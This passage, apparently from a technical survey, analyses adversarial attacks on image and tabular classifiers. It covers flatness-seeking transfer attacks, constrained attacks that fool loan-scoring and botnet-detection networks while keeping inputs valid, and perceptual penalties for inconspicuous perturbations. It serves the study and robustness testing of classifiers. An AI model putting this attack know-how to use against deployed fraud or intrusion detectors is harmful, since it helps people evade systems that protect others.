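where x′ is a random point near x̃. Sampling nearby points matters because the gradient at the top of any smooth peak inside the box is zero, whether the peak is sharp or broad. The slopes a little way from the top reveal the difference.

Negative Hessian trace regularisation (NHTR), which Long and colleagues proposed in 2025, penalises curvature instead of slope. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of the loss, one for each pair of pixels, and its trace is the sum of the entries for each pixel paired with itself. At a smooth peak inside the box, the trace is zero or negative, and a sharper peak has a more negative trace. NHTR therefore maximises the average of

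L(x′) + λ tr H(x′)

over random points x′ near x̃. Subtracting the trace, which looks like the natural way to penalise curvature, would make sharp peaks *more* attractive.

The table compares these methods on the two peaks in the example, and all of them select the broad one. For PGN, λ is 0.1. For NHTR, the values come from the finite-difference formula below with a distance of 0.1. They are computed at the tops of the peaks.

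| Quantity to maximise | Sharp peak | Broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the peak | 3 | 2.5 |
| Lowest loss within 0.1 (RAP) | 1 | 2.3 |
| Loss minus 0.1 times the slope nearby (PGN) | 1 | 2.3 |
| Weighted loss at three points (NHTR) | 1.6 | 2.36 |
| Average loss within 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The last row needs no penalty at all. Simply averaging the loss over nearby points also favours the broad peak.

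The trace isn't always negative near the maximum in an attack, because the highest loss in a box is often at an edge or corner, where the loss may still be rising. For example, a² is highest at the ends of the range from −1 to 1, and its second derivative is 2 there. A network of ReLUs is also linear within small regions, and the cross-entropy of a linear function curves upwards or not at all, so the trace is never negative inside such a region. Negative values measured on a network like Inception v3 must come from the borders between regions, where the slope changes suddenly.

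### Avoiding second derivatives

The gradient of PGN's penalty depends on second derivatives, and the Hessian of a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 72 billion entries. Finite differences make it unnecessary to compute them. Let g be the gradient at a point x and v = g/‖g‖₂ its direction. The gradient of ‖g‖₂ is Hv, the rate at which the gradient changes along v. Two gradients a small distance h apart are enough to estimate it:

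Hv ≈ (∇L(x) − ∇L(x − hv)) / h.

Substituting this into the gradient of L − λ‖∇L‖₂ gives

(1 − λ/h)∇L(x) + (λ/h)∇L(x − hv).

The attacker computes the gradient at x, steps back along it, computes a second gradient there and takes a weighted average of the two gradients. The penalty therefore requires one additional gradient for each sampled point.

For NHTR, Long and colleagues start from Hutchinson's estimator, which says that the trace equals the average of vᵀHv over random directions v with independent standard normal entries. This quantity is the curvature along v, and three values of the loss are enough to estimate it:

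vᵀHv ≈ (L(x + hv) + L(x − hv) − 2L(x)) / h².

They then replace the random directions with the gradient direction alone, because the loss tends to curve most along it. This saves computation, but the result is no longer the trace. If a loss has curvature −10 along one pixel and −1 along another, the trace is −11. When the gradient points along the second pixel, the estimate includes only the −1. Their statement that the method limits curvature in all directions is therefore true of the trace but not of the estimate they use.

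Putting the estimate into the objective and absorbing h² into λ gives

δL(x′) + ½(1 − δ)(L(x′ + hv) + L(x′ − hv)), with δ = 1 − 2λ.

Here δ is a weight, not the perturbation. Long and colleagues set it to 0.3, so the attack maximises a weighted average of the ordinary loss at three points, with weights of 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35.

The algorithm as written divides the gradient by its ℓ1 norm, so the total change over all 268,203 coordinates is only h, or about 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change per coordinate is then about 5 × 10⁻⁸, close to the rounding error of 32-bit numbers, and the three points would be almost identical. The code presumably divides by the average absolute value of the gradient instead of the sum.

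### A penalty or an average over altered copies?

A penalty adds a different quantity to the loss, and its gradient may oppose the main loss's gradient. Other transfer attacks keep the same loss and average it over altered copies of the image. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient. SSM randomly rescales the image's frequency components so that the perturbation doesn't depend on fine details that only the source model uses. These attacks have no penalty weight λ to choose, because every copy contributes the gradient of the same loss.

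The two approaches are closely related mathematically. If the attacker adds independent random noise n to each pixel, drawn uniformly from −ξ to ξ, a second-order approximation gives

average of L(x̃ + n) ≈ L(x̃) + (ξ²/6) tr H(x̃).

Plain averaging over noisy copies also penalizes curvature, because the average already contains the trace of the Hessian, with the same sign as in NHTR. This approximation is reliable only for small ξ, but PGN and NHTR use ξ = 3ε. When ε is 16, a sampled pixel can therefore differ from the adversarial image by up to 48 brightness levels. The final image must still stay within ε of the original, but the "flat" region these attacks look for is much larger than that box.

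The survey by Wang and colleagues tests both approaches on the same source model and images, so their results can be compared. Its published averages include the source model, ResNet-50, on which almost every attack succeeds. The averages below exclude it and cover seven other networks and five defences.

| Attack | What it does at each step, with momentum | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Uses the ordinary gradient | 33.1% |
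| GNP | Penalises the gradient norm at the current image | 38.9% |
| DIM | Uses one resized and padded copy | 45.6% |
| RAP | Uses the worst nearby point | 49.8% |
| GRA | Combines gradients from random nearby points | 65.4% |
| SSM | Averages over copies with altered frequencies | 66.3% |
| PGN | Penalises the gradient norm at random nearby points | 68.2% |
| MEF | Uses low-loss points around random nearby points | 75.7% |
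| OPS | Averages over random transformations and noise | 90.4% |

GNP and PGN both penalise the norm of the gradient, but PGN also averages over random nearby points, and its success rate is 29 percentage points higher. GRA averages this way without that penalty and comes within 3 percentage points of PGN. The averaging therefore seems to account for most of PGN's advantage over GNP. However, the attacks also differ in other ways, including GRA's rule for damping changes in the sign of the gradient, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

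MEF uses neighbourhood conditional sampling (NCS), the method of Qiu and colleagues. NCS picks random points near the image, moves each slightly in a direction expected to lower the loss, and averages the gradients there. It chooses that direction from gradients of earlier steps to save computation. The objective is the average loss at these points minus λ times the standard deviation of the loss. This penalises uneven loss in principle, but the stated λ is α/T, or about 0.0006. Under the reversal rule, the penalty can change the sign of a pixel's step only if the standard deviation's slope is at least 1,600 times as steep as the average loss's. Almost all of the attack's success must therefore come from where it samples, unless the code uses a different scale.

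### Are the comparisons fair?

Long and colleagues compared the flatness attacks on 1,000 images, with a general setting of ε = 16/255 and ten steps. The table gives the average success rate on five target models: ResNet-152, DenseNet-121, Inception-ResNet-v2 and the transformers Swin-B and DeiT-B.

| Source model | MI-FGSM | RAP | PGN | NHTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 31.2% | 53.8% | 64.1% | 69.7% |
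| ResNet-101 | 29.9% | 62.9% | 69.3% | 78.8% |
| ViT-B | 41.3% | 58.3% | 62.9% | 67.8% |

The order is the same for all three sources, and the differences are too large to be sampling noise. However, the attacks used very different amounts of computation. MI-FGSM computes one gradient per step. With 20 sampled points, NCS computes 20 per step, PGN 40 and NHTR 60. Over ten steps, NHTR therefore computes 600 gradients and MI-FGSM 10. Long and colleagues timed a batch of ten images at 21.1 seconds for PGN and 33.3 seconds for NHTR, but gave no time for MI-FGSM.

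More computation doesn't fully explain the gain. RAP took 55.5 seconds on the same batch and transferred less well than either. In the tests by Qiu and colleagues, NCS needed half as many gradients as PGN and usually succeeded more often. With Inception v3 as the source, NCS had a success rate of 86.2% on ResNet-101, compared with 81.2% for PGN. On Inception v4 the rates were 91.2% and 90.6%, a difference no larger than the variation between ten random runs. How an attack uses its gradients also matters, but the comparison with MI-FGSM can't show how much of the gain comes from flatness.

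A better control would be an attack that averages the ordinary loss over 60 random nearby points. Long and colleagues ran a similar test when they varied the weight δ from 0.1 to 0.9 and found the best transfer at 0.3. They didn't report results for a weight of 1, which would have removed the curvature term and left plain averaging. That setting would have needed only a third as many gradients, so a fair test would have to triple the number of samples.

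Tuning can favour a new attack as well. Long and colleagues chose δ and ξ based on success on the same five target models used for the main results. For the competing attacks, they used the settings recommended in earlier papers, which may not be the best for these models. Qiu and colleagues also chose their settings based on success on black-box target models, which a real attacker without access to the target can't do. Choosing the settings on one group of models and reporting results on another would remove the problem.

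Results for the same attack can also differ widely between papers. Long and colleagues report that RAP, computed on Inception v3, succeeded on 54.3% of images against an adversarially trained version of that network. Qiu and colleagues report 16.3% for what appears to be the same pair of models and the same bound. Different images or model weights are an unlikely explanation, because the two papers report similar rates for PGN, 65.4% and 65.0%. When Long and colleagues computed RAP on three networks at once, its success on the same target fell to 27.4%, even though the extra networks helped every other attack they tested both ways. RAP's settings or code must have differed between these tests.

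The survey reduces such problems by running all the attacks in one framework. In its results, 10 of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VMI-FGSM had a lower average success rate than VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using the average gradient of nearby points. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that some papers compared their methods with weak baselines. But VMI-FGSM also samples many points at each step, so some of the attacks it outperformed may be better when given the same amount of computation.

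The survey doesn't equalise computation either. Its standard setting fixes the number of steps, but an attack can compute one gradient or several dozen in each step. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation each attack uses, compare attacks mainly with others of the same type, and save adversarial images in an ordinary file format before testing them. The comparison between penalties and averaging above crosses their categories, so it is only suggestive. To settle it, a tester would have to give every attack the same number of gradients per image and plot success against that number.

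## Extra terms that keep the altered input valid or inconspicuous

An altered input that fools a classifier can still be useless to the attacker. A bank's software will reject a loan application whose total debt doesn't equal the sum of its listed debts, and a person may notice a blotchy photograph. The max norm limits the size of each change but doesn't rule out either problem, so some attacks add loss terms that penalise broken rules or visible changes.

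### Turning rules into penalties

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) introduced constrained PGD (C-PGD) for tabular data whose features obey known rules. The attacker writes each rule as a formula, and C-PGD converts it into a penalty that is zero when the rule holds and grows with the size of the violation.

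| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| u equals v | Absolute difference between u and v |
| u is at most v | max(0, u − v) |
| u is one of several values | Distance from u to the nearest of them |
| Two rules both hold | Sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two rules holds | Smaller of their penalties |

If a loan must run for 36 or 60 months, for example, a value of 40 has a penalty of 4.

Each iteration has four parts:

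1. Compute the gradient of the main loss and subtract the gradients of the penalties, each with a weight of 1.
2. Take the sign of the result and move each feature by α.
3. Repair the rules that the penalties don't cover, by changing features until the rules hold.
4. Project the input back inside the perturbation bound.

Only convex penalties enter the gradient, and repair handles the others. One rule that needs repair links the monthly instalment I to the loan L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

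I = LR(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

For a loan of $10,000 at 1% interest a month over 36 months, the instalment is $332.14. If the attack lowers the loan to $9,500, the repair step sets the instalment to $315.54.

### One rule with numbers

Suppose an application lists debts of 3 and 2 and a total of 5, in thousands of dollars. The slopes of the main loss are 0.5 and 0.2 for the two debts and −0.3 for the total. The penalty is |total − first debt − second debt|.

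The rule holds at the clean input, so the penalty and its gradient are zero and the first step follows the main loss alone. With α = 0.1, this step changes the debts to 3.1 and 2.1 and the total to 4.9, which breaks the rule by 0.3. The penalty's gradient is now (1, 1, −1), and subtracting it from the main loss's gradient gives (−0.5, −0.8, 0.7). All three signs have reversed, so the second step returns to the clean input, and the attack alternates between these two points forever.

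If the main loss were ten times as steep, the combined gradient would be (4, 1, −2). No sign would reverse, and the violation would grow with every step, because the penalty's slope for each feature stays at 1 however large the violation becomes.

Yet raising the first debt by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 keeps the input valid, because the total stays at 5, and increases the loss by 0.03.

### How often constrained PGD succeeded

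Simonetto and colleagues attacked one neural network that scores loan applications and another that detects traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers). They used 4,000 applications and 389 traffic records. The table gives the percentage of inputs for which each attack found a valid input within the bound, a misclassified input, and a single input that was both.

| Data | Attack | Valid | Misclassified | Both |
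|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0.00 | 22.20 | 0.00 |
| Loans | PGD, then a solver | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Loans | C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| Loans | Genetic search | 100.00 | 99.90 | 97.48 |
| Botnets | PGD | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Botnets | PGD, then a solver | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Botnets | C-PGD | 0.00 | 17.57 | 0.00 |
| Botnets | Genetic search | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

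The solver looks for a valid input close to the one that PGD produced. On the botnet data it always found one, but the network classified all of them correctly. The genetic search, called MoEvA2, repeatedly combines and randomly alters a population of candidates and keeps the best. It treats misclassification, small changes and validity as three separate goals, so it needs no weights to balance them. Its results show that almost every input had a valid adversarial example, so C-PGD's failures don't mean that the networks are robust.

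Simonetto and colleagues attribute the botnet result to the number of rules. There are 360, and their gradients often point in different or opposite directions. The figures fit this explanation, since adding the penalties cut the misclassification rate from 100% to 17.57% without making any input valid.

They also proposed a defence that adds new features to the data, each tied to existing features by a rule with no useful gradient. On the loan data, C-PGD's success fell from 9.85% to zero, while the genetic search still succeeded on 80.43% of applications. Testing with C-PGD alone would have made the defence look effective when it had only masked the gradient.

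### What CAPGD changed

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) suspected that C-PGD has four weaknesses: its step sizes follow a fixed schedule, it ignores whether the loss is rising, it doesn't check the rules between steps, and it starts only from the clean input. The third criticism is puzzling, because the 2021 formula includes a repair in every iteration.

The replacement attack, CAPGD, takes its momentum and its rule for halving the step size from Auto-PGD. It repairs the input after every step and runs from both the clean input and a random start. It bounds the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation, and its published update uses the gradient itself instead of the gradient's sign.

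CAPGD repairs only rules that set one feature equal to a formula of the others. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, an earlier version from 2023, explains that this avoids circular repairs, in which satisfying one rule breaks another. In that version, the attack also rounds whole-number features towards their original values. A count raised from 3 to 4.6 becomes 4, not 5, so rounding can't push it past its limit.

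The table gives the accuracy of TabNet, one of the five network designs tested, on four datasets. An invalid input counts as correctly classified.

| Data | Clean | C-PGD | CAPGD | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web addresses | 93.4% | 88.5% | 19.3% | 17.5% |
| Loans | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Hospital patients | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% |
| Botnets | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

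CAPGD also found adversarial examples for all 132 inputs on which C-PGD succeeded anywhere in the study. But the comparison probably understates what C-PGD can do. Like the other gradient attacks in the table, C-PGD had only ten steps, whereas it had 1,000 in the 2021 tests. Its step size starts at ε/10 and is divided by 10 after each step. If each step has its nominal length, the attack can move only about 0.11ε from the clean input in ten steps.

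When Simonetto and colleagues removed the adaptive step size from CAPGD, TabNet's accuracy on the hospital data rose from 10.2% to 42.3%. Removing the repair raised the model's accuracy on the loan data from 6.3% to 30.4% but made no measurable difference on the phishing or hospital data. For the phishing data, this may be because CAPGD repairs only equations, while the phishing rules are if-then rules or inequalities, such as a host name being no longer than the full address.

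CAPGD failed on all five networks under the botnet rules, and more gradient steps didn't help. Simonetto and colleagues therefore combined it with the slower genetic search in an attack called CAA, which tries CAPGD first and runs the genetic search only on the inputs where CAPGD fails. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies CAPGD and CAA to large pre-trained models for tables.

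### Penalising visible colour changes

For photographs, the usual worry is that someone will notice the change, and the max norm measures only roughly how noticeable it is. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025) point out in *DASH* that an attacker can't clip an image to a limit on a perceptual measure the way one clips it to the ε-box. But most perceptual measures have a gradient, so they can be added to the loss as penalties.

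PerC-AL penalises the colour distance, which the supplement to *DASH* writes as

Σ |ΔE|, summed over all pixels,

where ΔE is the difference between a pixel's original and altered colours. The attack uses CIEDE2000, a formula designed to match how people see colour. According to Rony and colleagues, people generally can't see a difference below 1, need to look closely for one between 1 and 2, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance. CIEDE2000 takes more computation than a norm. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) therefore uses the older CIELAB distance, which is less accurate but much simpler.

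A colour-distance penalty discourages colour shifts that people would see and allows larger numerical changes where the eye is less sensitive. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that replaces the ℓ2 norm with colour distance. Its perturbations can have larger norms and still go unnoticed.

However, adding up the colour differences over all pixels can penalise an invisible change more than a visible one. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an invisible tint with ΔE = 0.5 everywhere gives a sum of 25,088, while a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in a completely different colour, with ΔE = 50, gives only 5,000.

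### Penalising coarse or fine changes

SSAH, an attack from 2022, penalises changes to an image's low frequencies, its broad areas of light and dark. A penalty of this kind has the general form

‖W(x + δ) − W(x)‖,

where W keeps only the coarse part of the image. SSAH obtains that part with a wavelet transform, which in its simplest form averages neighbouring pixels. The penalty steers the perturbation into fine texture and edges, where people are less likely to notice it.

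Total variation does the reverse. It adds up the differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels:

TV(δ) = Σ (|δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ| + |δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − δᵢ,ⱼ|),

where i and j are the row and column. As a penalty, it discourages speckled noise and favours smooth patches. Defenders use the same quantity to remove noise from an image before classifying it. Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show how the two penalties disagree:

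| Changes to the two pixels | Change in their average | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| +0.03 and +0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| +0.03 and −0.03 | 0 | 0.06 |

Neither penalty limits the size of every perturbation. A perturbation that brightens every pixel equally has zero total variation, however large it is, and a fine checkerboard can leave the local averages unchanged at any strength. Both penalties therefore work best inside a max-norm bound, although SSAH's designers also ran it without a limit on the ℓ2 norm or the colour distance.

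*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022), the paper that introduced SSAH, compares three untargeted attacks on ImageNet:

| Attack | Steps | Success rate | Low-frequency change | Colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 1,000 | 99.27% | 0.67 | 152.51 |
| PerC-AL | 1,000 | 98.78% | 1.59 | 90.62 |
| SSAH | 200 | 98.01% | 0.06 | 124.32 |

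PerC-AL has the smallest colour distance and SSAH the smallest low-frequency change, so each does best on the quantity it penalises. But PerC-AL changes low frequencies more than Carlini and Wagner's attack does, even though that attack uses no perceptual measure. A low score on one measure is therefore weak evidence that people won't notice the perturbation.

### Learned perceptual distance

LPIPS compares two images by how differently a trained image-recognition network responds to them:

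LPIPS = Σₗ 1/(HₗWₗ) Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ − y̌ₗ)‖².

Here ŷₗ and y̌ₗ are the features that layer l computes for the two images at one position. The inner sum runs over all positions in the layer, which is Hₗ high and Wₗ wide. The weights wₗ, fitted in advance, set how much each feature counts, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. The penalty discourages changes to edges, textures and shapes that the network detects.

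Rony and colleagues minimise LPIPS instead of a norm, and an attacker can also add it as a penalty inside the ε-box. Like other squared distances, this penalty can't affect a first step taken from the clean image. LPIPS also relies on a neural network, which may have adversarial examples of its own, so an attack could find a visible change with a small LPIPS distance.

### Success against visibility

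Nafi and colleagues compared eight attacks on adversarially trained networks, using 1,000 test images from each dataset. Their own attack, DASH, runs ten existing attacks and takes a weighted average of the resulting images. It feeds that average into a second stage and then a third. DASH learns the weights by minimising

1.3 × (probability of the true class) + (1 − SSIM),

where SSIM, or structural similarity, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. The table shows five of the attacks on a CIFAR-10 network by Bartoldson and colleagues. SSIM runs up to 100 for identical images, and lower is better for LPIPS and FID. DiffAttack and AdvAD use diffusion models to make their changes look natural.

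| Attack | Success | Success after JPEG compression | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 97.27% | 61.62% | 95.25 | 0.0206 | 55.25 |
| AutoAttack | 73.24% | 71.88% | 87.51 | 0.0264 | 53.05 |
| DiffAttack | 73.60% | 73.30% | 82.90 | 0.0369 | 51.60 |
| AdvAD | 61.30% | 60.70% | 83.50 | 0.0269 | 49.37 |
| DASH | 97.62% | 97.32% | 93.89 | 0.0132 | 49.17 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack, whose only penalty is the squared ℓ2 norm, scored better than both diffusion-based attacks on success rate, SSIM and LPIPS, but worse on FID. JPEG compression undid more than a third of its successes but almost none of DASH's, probably because DASH keeps lowering the probability of the true class after the predicted label has changed.

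However, the attacks didn't work under equal limits. Nafi and colleagues set ε to 7/255 for the attacks inside DASH, but tried several settings for its competitors and reported the best. AutoAttack probably had a larger bound here, because at the standard bound of 8/255 it fools the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues on only about a quarter of the images, not 73%.

DASH's later stages may also let the total perturbation exceed its bound. On a CIFAR-100 network, adding a second stage raised the attack's success rate from 72.85% to 100%. Nafi and colleagues suggest that further stages help the attack escape poor local optima, but the second stage also raised LPIPS from 0.0027 to 0.0115. If each stage applies the bound relative to the previous stage's output, two stages can change a pixel by up to 14/255.

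They also tried LPIPS in place of SSIM as the penalty and describe the results as similar, but the final LPIPS was higher with the LPIPS penalty (0.0155) than with the SSIM penalty (0.0139). This is probably because 1 − SSIM was about four times as large as LPIPS in the SSIM run, so an LPIPS penalty with the same weight would contribute less to the loss. No people judged the images in this comparison.

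### A protective perturbation with three loss terms

Some people add perturbations to their own photographs to stop others from using an image generator to imitate them. The generator is a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise in many steps. Someone who wants to train it on the protected photographs can first purify them, by adding noise and letting another diffusion model remove it along with the protection. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, designed AntiPure to attack the purifying model. It uses 100 steps of PGD to maximise

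L_ddpm + 0.5 e^(ᾱ−1) L_fre + 0.5 e^(L_err).

- L_ddpm is the diffusion model's training loss, the squared error in its prediction of the noise.
- L_fre measures fine detail in the model's estimate of the clean image. AntiPure splits the estimate into patches, expresses each as a sum of wave patterns, averages the coefficients of the finest patterns and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
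- L_err is minus the squared difference between two noise predictions, one made with the correct noise level and one with a wrong level. Raising it makes the model less able to adjust its denoising to the noise level.

The number ᾱ is close to 1 when the image contains little noise and falls as noise increases. The factor e^(ᾱ−1) therefore gives the frequency term the most weight at low noise, when the model is generating fine detail. Since L_err is never positive, e^(L_err) lies between 0 and 1, and each extra term adds at most 0.5 to the objective.

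This rescaling balances the values of the terms, but a sign step depends on their gradients. The exponential multiplies the gradient of L_err by e^(L_err), which is never above 1, so it can only weaken that term, although Yang and colleagues write that it makes the optimisation of L_err slightly more aggressive.

All three terms are used within a max-norm bound of 16/255 on pixels scaled from −1 to 1, equivalent to 8/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. To test them, Yang and colleagues protected photographs of 50 people from each of two face datasets, purified the protected photographs and trained an image generator on the results. Protection is better when the generated images are further from real ones (a higher FID) and look less like the person (a lower face match).

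| Loss | CelebA-HQ: FID | CelebA-HQ: face match | VGGFace2: FID | VGGFace2: face match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_ddpm alone | 69.06 | 0.629 | 76.32 | 0.596 |
| With L_fre | 65.69 | 0.625 | 74.90 | 0.564 |
| With L_err | 74.42 | 0.649 | 76.75 | 0.590 |
| With both | 81.15 | 0.611 | 90.77 | 0.548 |

The frequency term alone lowered the face match but made FID slightly worse. The noise-level term alone did little on VGGFace2 and made the face match worse on CelebA-HQ. Together, the two terms did much better than their separate effects would suggest. On VGGFace2, the frequency term changed FID by −1.4 and the noise-level term by +0.4, but the combination changed it by +14.5. The pattern was the same with a second way of training the generator. Yang and colleagues believe that disrupting how the model identifies the noise level makes its fine detail easier to disturb. They didn't test the two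 extra terms without L_ddpm, so the ablation doesn't show how much the training loss contributes.

Compared with equal weights of 0.5, a weight of 0.25 on the frequency term and 0.75 on the noise-level term improved two results, raising FID on VGGFace2 to 96.33 and lowering the face match to 0.543. A third measure of image quality was better with equal weights.

Under the same bound, AntiPure also had the lowest LPIPS in three of four comparisons with earlier protection methods. Yang and colleagues plausibly credit the frequency term, but they didn't measure LPIPS without it.

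### Penalty, projection or repair?

A penalty is the most flexible of the three methods because it needs only a gradient, but it permits violations, as C-PGD's results on the botnet data show. Projection guarantees that the rule holds, provided there is a practical way to find the nearest valid input. Repair needs only a formula for one feature, so it is the natural choice for totals and instalments.

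Neither guarantee means that the attack will succeed. In the debt example, the first sign step produced debts of 3.1 and 2.1 and a total of 4.9. The nearest valid point is the clean application, so projection would undo the whole step. Repair would set the total to 5.2, which satisfies the rule and raises the loss by 0.01.

However, that total has moved twice as far as the bound of 0.1 on each feature allows. C-PGD projects after repairing, so it would lower the total to 5.1 and break the rule again. CAPGD repairs last, so it would satisfy the rule but exceed the bound.

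For an equation like this one, the attacker can avoid the conflict by substituting the rule into the loss before computing the gradient. The total is then no longer a separate feature, and its slope of −0.3 adds to the slope of each debt, giving 0.2 and −0.1. A single sign step raises the first debt and lowers the second, which is the best valid change within the bound.

Whichever method the attacker chooses, the tester has to check the final input, after any rounding, against the rule itself rather than rely on the penalty in the loss. CAA counts an attack as successful only if the input obeys every rule, stays within the perturbation bound and receives the wrong label. The tester also has to check any visual requirement on the final image, either against a stated limit on the colour distance or LPIPS, or by having people look at the images.
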